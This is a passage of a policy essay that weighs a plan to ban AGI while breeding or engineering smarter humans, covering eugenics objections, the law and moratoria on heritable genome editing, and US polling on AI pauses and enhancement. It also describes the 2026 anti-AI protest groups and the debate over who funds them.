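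*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more optimistic. It argues that people can guide their own values better than laboratories can guide an AI's, because people can observe their own minds, and that greater intelligence could help them understand themselves better. But people often misjudge their own motives. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. The people close to someone may therefore be a better safeguard than that person's introspection. For example, a husband might notice that his wife has become colder since her operation.

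An enhanced child has no earlier values to drift from, but like any child, she could grow up to want something very different from what her parents hoped. The new risk is that her abilities would set her apart from nearly everyone she met, and she might care less about other people as a result.

### An advocate's list of dangers

Benson-Tilsen also lists the dangers of genetic methods in "Potential perils of germline genomic engineering", partly to find out how to pursue those methods well. Several of the dangers in *HIA and X-risk part 2* would matter even if nobody were building AGI.

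One worry is that, if there are good reasons for caution, the first parents to use enhancement may be those who ignore them. These parents might be overconfident, hostile to regulation, or inclined to recruit their children to a cause, and the children might take after them. A voluntary limit could make this worse by leaving the first enhanced children to the least careful parents and clinics.

He also worries that a large early group might become a close community whose members make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another, while the public trusts them too much. That risk weakens the hope that separate teams of enhanced researchers could check each other's work on alignment. Raising them in different countries, with different teachers, would help a little.

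More generally, nobody understands people at the far end of the range, so nobody could predict what tendencies they might share. One could try to guard against this by selecting for kindness or good judgement as well as IQ. Benson-Tilsen says an embryo could be given genes for exceptional health and sanity. But traits of character are harder to measure than IQ, and choosing them for a child is more troubling than choosing her ability. A commenter on *Genomic emancipation* feared that parents, cults or dictatorships would use the power to choose character to control the next generation's values, and wanted it kept off limits.

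### The charge of eugenics

The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* warns that altering embryos could introduce "a new era of eugenics", with new or worse forms of inequality, discrimination and conflict. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. In the first half of the twentieth century, governments acting on their ideas forced or pressured hundreds of thousands of people into sterilisation, and Nazi Germany went on to commit mass murder.

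Supporters of enhancement usually answer that those governments used coercion, whereas parents today would choose for themselves. This difference is important, because a woman who pays a clinic to test her embryos suffers nothing like the harm of forced sterilisation by the state.

Benson-Tilsen nevertheless thinks the answer is too easy. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he imagines a government that pays light-skinned people to have children. The policy forces nobody to do anything, but it is plainly eugenic and wrong. So is a social movement that shames poor people out of having children. Similar pressure could develop around embryo screening. The Hastings Center mentions the argument that parents may be morally obliged to pick the embryo with the best prospects. If most people came to believe this, they might blame an ill child's parents for having declined screening, and insurers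 might want to do the same.

Benson-Tilsen says the core of eugenics is the belief that some traits are good, that they matter to everyone, and that "we" should therefore make sure future children have them. Unlike a eugenicist, he thinks no one should decide for everyone which traits are good. Each set of parents would decide for their own child, with a very strong right not to intervene at all. He also wants unbiased genetic counselling, laws against genetic discrimination, and limits on monopolies.

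Some critics object that even two parents exert too much control when they impose their idea of a good child. Others could argue that millions of private choices may produce much the same population a eugenicist would have planned. If nearly every couple selects for height and IQ, short people and people with learning disabilities will become rarer and may find less support. Benson-Tilsen's rules would reduce this effect, but they couldn't prevent it without restricting the choices he wants to protect.

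The plan to solve alignment is also hard to reconcile with his principle. He writes that society shouldn't make reproduction a collective goal unless absolutely necessary, yet he wants many extraordinarily intelligent people to be born because humanity needs them. He can say that scientists should only develop the methods and let parents decide, and he does defend parents' right to choose genes that would help a child benefit others. But then there might be too few children with the right abilities, or too few who cared about alignment. A government that believed everyone would otherwise die could easily decide that collective control was necessary.

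### What the law already forbids

More than 40 countries formally prohibit altering the genes of future children, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* lists the United States among the places with a ban. Congress imposes the American ban indirectly, through a clause it has attached to annual spending bills since 2015. The clause stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and it would lapse if Congress left it out. It doesn't cover selecting among unedited embryos, a service American clinics already sell.

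In May 2025 three organisations representing much of the gene-therapy field called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says the call followed a conference in Washington that March, and describes the technique as far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. ISCT (2025) lists the statement's three reasons: evidence that editing is safe is lacking, few cases need it as other therapies improve, and there is no global ethical consensus. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

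The organisations have since had to defend their position. In October 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that the company had been looking at countries that might permit the work. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) criticised "commercial efforts to normalize" editing, without naming a company, and rejected the claim that the technology was ready. A news item listed by ISCT in June 2026 supports that caution, reporting that base editing in human embryos had repaired some mutations and created others.

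The terms of the moratorium are as unsettled as those of the proposed pauses on AI. The original call was for ten years. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues for "at least" ten, lasting until robust ethical, legal and governance frameworks exist. A ten-year moratorium would end in 2035, just before the earliest plausible date for heavy editing, so it would hardly delay Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. The objection about medical need is a bigger obstacle, because a healthy embryo has no medical need for a higher IQ, however safe editing becomes.

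### Whether the same people can ask for both

Many people who want to ban AGI say that AI companies can't restrain themselves because each is afraid of its rivals. Clinics that sell human enhancement could easily end up in the same position. If one offered a gain of 10 IQ points and another offered 20, the second would attract more customers, and parents would worry about their child falling behind classmates. Governments might worry about falling behind other governments. The taboo on editing embryos has hardly faced that pressure so far.

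Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say that they distrust both industries and want laws for both. Benson-Tilsen's position is harder to defend, because he would give the state almost no say in reproductive choices but needs states to hold AGI back for decades. He can point out that states committed the worst abuses of eugenics, and that a bad genetic choice harms one family while a bad AGI could kill everyone. These points justify treating the two differently, but it's still unclear who would make clinics go slowly, unless governments made full use of his exception for large, untested changes.

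Stanford Magazine's *Danger Ahead* reports that the legal scholar Henry Greely judges enhancement by how safe and fair it is and whether anyone is coerced. At least on safety, restraint is likely to work better for enhancement than for AGI. A company can train a new model in months and run thousands of copies as soon as it is finished. An enhanced child takes about two decades to grow up and can't copy herself, so people have time to notice a problem and stop enhancing others the same way.

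Human improvement can also proceed in smaller steps. AI developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, whereas a clinic that changes a few genetic variants has some idea of the largest effect to expect. The recipients would also still be human, with largely familiar motives. They could describe their own experience, would depend on other people for food, friendship and hospital care, and could be arrested if they committed a crime.

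These differences make human enhancement much less likely than AGI to end in extinction, but they don't protect the children themselves. A developer can delete a model that turns out badly, but a child with a painful disorder has to live with it and may pass it on.

These limits also depend on nobody being in a hurry. Doctors who waited for the first group of enhanced children to grow up would need the ban on AGI to last until about 2097. If the ban began to weaken in 2055, supporters would have a strong reason to enhance the next children heavily without waiting. They could say that somebody less careful was about to build AGI, which is what the AI companies say now.

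## How much public support each half has

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI developed more slowly or under strict safety rules. Only a minority, usually between a fifth and a third, choose a ban or a pause when the poll includes a milder option. Editing genes to make people more intelligent, or giving healthy people brain implants, is much less popular.

### Never, not yet, or more slowly

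The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and released the results alongside its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% would allow it once developers could show it was safe. The first answer matches the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill, while the second is closer to the *Statement*.

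People were more lenient about "expert-level" AI, which is roughly AGI. Only 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe. A permanent ban on AGI, which Stop AI wants, had little more than half the support of a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, summed up the poll in the institute's press release by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll, 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible, so his 95% includes everyone who gave any other answer, some of whom may have had no firm opinion.

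The institute campaigns for a ban, so polls by neutral bodies are better evidence. These bodies mostly ask about the speed of AI development. An AP-NORC survey appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos survey in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and a Quinnipiac University survey in the Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Fox News describes two polls of its own in *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Two other polls asked directly about bans, but their sponsors are less neutral. Data for Progress, whose results are in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, is a progressive firm, and the AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI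 Safety Majority*, is a think tank that argues for government oversight of AI.

| Pollster and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Fox News, January 2026, 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly | About 60%, 30% and 6% |
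| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Required safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| The same voters | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% to 25% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% to 13% |
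| AP-NORC, October 2026, US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac, late 2026, Americans | Pause powerful AI until its safety can be assessed, slow it down, keep the present pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |

The AI Policy Institute's two questions are the most informative because the wording of the ban was identical in both. Support for the ban was 21% when the alternative was compulsory safety standards and 63% when the alternative was no regulation. So about two-fifths of voters would choose a ban over no regulation but would rather have standards. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want neither an outright ban nor complete freedom for the companies.

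Quinnipiac gave people four options and found much the same preference. Over three-quarters wanted AI to slow down or pause, but more chose slowing than pausing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports, from a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Data for Progress found much higher support for the Sanders-Casar bill, partly because people could only support or oppose it and had to judge the temporary pause and the permanent ban together. Still, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the proposal, and that much Republican support is unusual for a bill from two progressives.

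This opposition predates the incidents of 2026. In September 2023, 63% of people in a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. But nobody knows how people would feel twenty years into a ban, especially if they thought it was keeping a cure from them. In an Ipsos survey from March 2026, listed in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% said AI development needed to slow down, yet 76% said people needed to keep up with its progress. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, although 81% put safety ahead of leading the race.

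The federal government would have to enforce a ban, but 63% of voters in the January Fox News poll lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly.

### Support for enhancement

The best-known surveys on enhancement are several years older. In spring 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 2,537 American adults whether changing a baby's genes would be an appropriate use of medical technology or would take it too far. While 72% called it appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, only 19% called it appropriate for making the baby more intelligent, and 80% said that went too far. Pew asked a similar question in 20 places around the world in 2019 and 2020. The median share who accepted editing for intelligence was 14%, but in India it was 64%.

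Support for brain implants was no higher. In November 2021, Pew asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and the rest weren't sure. One in five would want an implant themselves. About six in ten said the idea would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off.

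Embryo screening is more popular than gene editing, at least when people imagine using it themselves. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked about 6,800 Americans to imagine free services that would raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. For embryo screening, 38% said they were more likely than not to use it, compared with 28% for gene editing and 68% for a course to prepare for the college entrance test. Rémy Furrer and colleagues surveyed 1,435 American adults in a study published in 2024. About three-quarters approved of screening embryos for diseases, but only about a third approved of screening for behavioural traits, a category that included intelligence.

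These preferences are inconvenient for Yudkowsky and Soares because the method people mind least, embryo screening, adds only a few IQ points. People are much warier of heavy editing and implants. The surveys also asked about ordinary parents and patients, not about a small programme meant to save humanity. Someone who objects to parents buying intelligence might accept such a programme, or might find it more sinister.

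### How many people campaign

If 30% of American adults want a pause, as Quinnipiac's figure suggests, that is about 80 million people. The groups campaigning for a pause are tiny by comparison.

The most widely repeated figures on their growth come from a report in *The Guardian* in early October 2026. Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine sports site, reposted the story, and *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on the Croatian education site srednja.hr, credits the same figures to *The Guardian*. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, which has groups in 17 countries, doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident. They peaked at 681 in the week in September when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Signing up takes much less commitment than volunteering every week.

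Pull The Plug, a British group launched in January 2026, has about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40. It isn't strictly part of the movement for a ban. On its *About Us* page, the group says it is not "anti-AI" and wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about the technology.

In the United States, Humans in Control is preparing for the 2028 presidential primaries. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, took over in August. Its paid staff train volunteers, who then recruit and lead their own teams. The group says it is too early to tell whether those teams will keep going without close direction from staff.

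Campaigners seem to recruit people more easily by opposing local data centres than by warning of extinction. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity known for defending green-belt land, told *The Guardian* that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000. Many of those supporters would probably be satisfied if the companies built the data centres elsewhere.

### The protests of November 2026

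About 150 people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on Saturday 14 November, according to an AFP report carried by the Greek site Enikos. Stop the AI Race organised the protest ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and asked them to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities.

The following weekend PauseAI's British branch marched through London. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, using a report from the Anadolu news agency, put the crowd in the hundreds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts it at around 1,000, but no other report confirms this. A march in February, which PauseAI UK called the largest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI, drew about 300 people at its peak and 500 over the whole day, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*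 If Mills is right, the London crowd at least doubled in nine months, but it was still small for a city where large marches draw hundreds of thousands.

The February march brought together PauseAI, which worries mainly about future systems, and Pull The Plug, which worries mainly about current harms. Pull The Plug planned its own march for 5 December. On the sign-up form, it invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade-union or student blocs, and listed surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage among its concerns. People who march for those reasons may well support strong regulation without wanting AGI banned.

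### Polite and disruptive tactics

PauseAI hands out leaflets, marches and lobbies. After one of its training weekends, several volunteers arranged meetings with their members of the European Parliament. Pull The Plug prefers direct action. In the autumn its activists interrupted a technology dinner in London where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, unfurled a banner and posted a video of it on Instagram. Another member's speech from a chair at an AI conference got 153,000 likes.

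Stop AI goes further and has blockaded OpenAI's offices. UnHerd compares its approach to that of radical British climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion. Techdirt reports that a judge issued an arrest warrant for one of its activists after he missed a court hearing. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. *The Guardian* believed she was the first anti-AI protester imprisoned for direct action.

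Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, calls disruptive protest "extremely counterproductive" because AI companies can use it to portray the whole movement as criminal. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April, OpenAI's Chris Lehane tried something similar, blaming the rhetoric of "doomers". Interrupting a dinner is very different from throwing a bomb, but people who hear about both in the same week may not distinguish between them.

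### Who pays for the campaigns

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that rich technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the past decade, mostly to influence elite institutions. More recently, campaigners have started paying for popular videos. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, while one video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million.

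*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan conservative newsletter The Dossier, accuses Humans First of pretending to be a grassroots group. It says the group was set up by two employees of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received over $12 million from the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It includes no reply from Humans First. It also calls the group a vehicle for censorship, which doesn't follow from who founded it. The article concedes that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck may be sincerely worried about AI.

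Some groups are fairly open about taking money from AI insiders. Pull The Plug's organisers told *The Guardian* that their backer works in the AI industry, but didn't name the person. Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute answers doubts about the movement's breadth by pointing out that Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders are all on the same side.

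Critics also suspect that the campaigns help Anthropic, because Moskovitz and another major safety donor, Jaan Tallinn, invested in it early. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he thinks many advocates risk being too friendly with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. A ban on AGI would hurt Anthropic as much as its rivals, so the suspicion is more plausible for groups that ask only for regulation.

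The money may well explain why some small groups have staff and professional videos. It doesn't explain the poll results well, because most Americans already opposed superintelligence in 2023, before the institute began funding creators on this scale.

### Adding enhancement to the demand

The surveys on bans and on enhancement polled different people at different times, so they allow only a rough estimate of how many people want both. If 19% accept gene editing for intelligence, at most 19% can accept it and also want a halt to superhuman AI. If the two opinions are unrelated, the share is about 12%, which is 19% of the 64% who want a halt.

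Under the same assumption, about 51% of the public would want the halt but think editing for intelligence goes too far, and about 7% would accept the editing but not the halt. Adding a demand for editing to a campaign for the halt would reduce its support overall if more than about one in seven of the 51% left, even if all of the 7% joined. Most of the 7% probably wouldn't join, since people who like enhancement often hope that AGI will provide it.

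This inference relies on old surveys, and people don't always abandon a cause because they dislike one of its demands. Someone who thinks AI could kill her children might put up with a research programme she finds distasteful. The coalition's leaders would be harder to keep, because Bannon's allies and the Catholic Church object to altering humans on principle. Calling for enhancement would also make it easier for critics to portray the campaigns as a project of rich technologists, particularly if some of the campaigns' donors welcomed it.

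Medical research would be a safer addition to the call for a ban, because large majorities accept gene editing and embryo screening to prevent disease. But it wouldn't produce the researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares want. In San Francisco, some protesters carried placards with the title of their book, but the protest asked only for the treaty.
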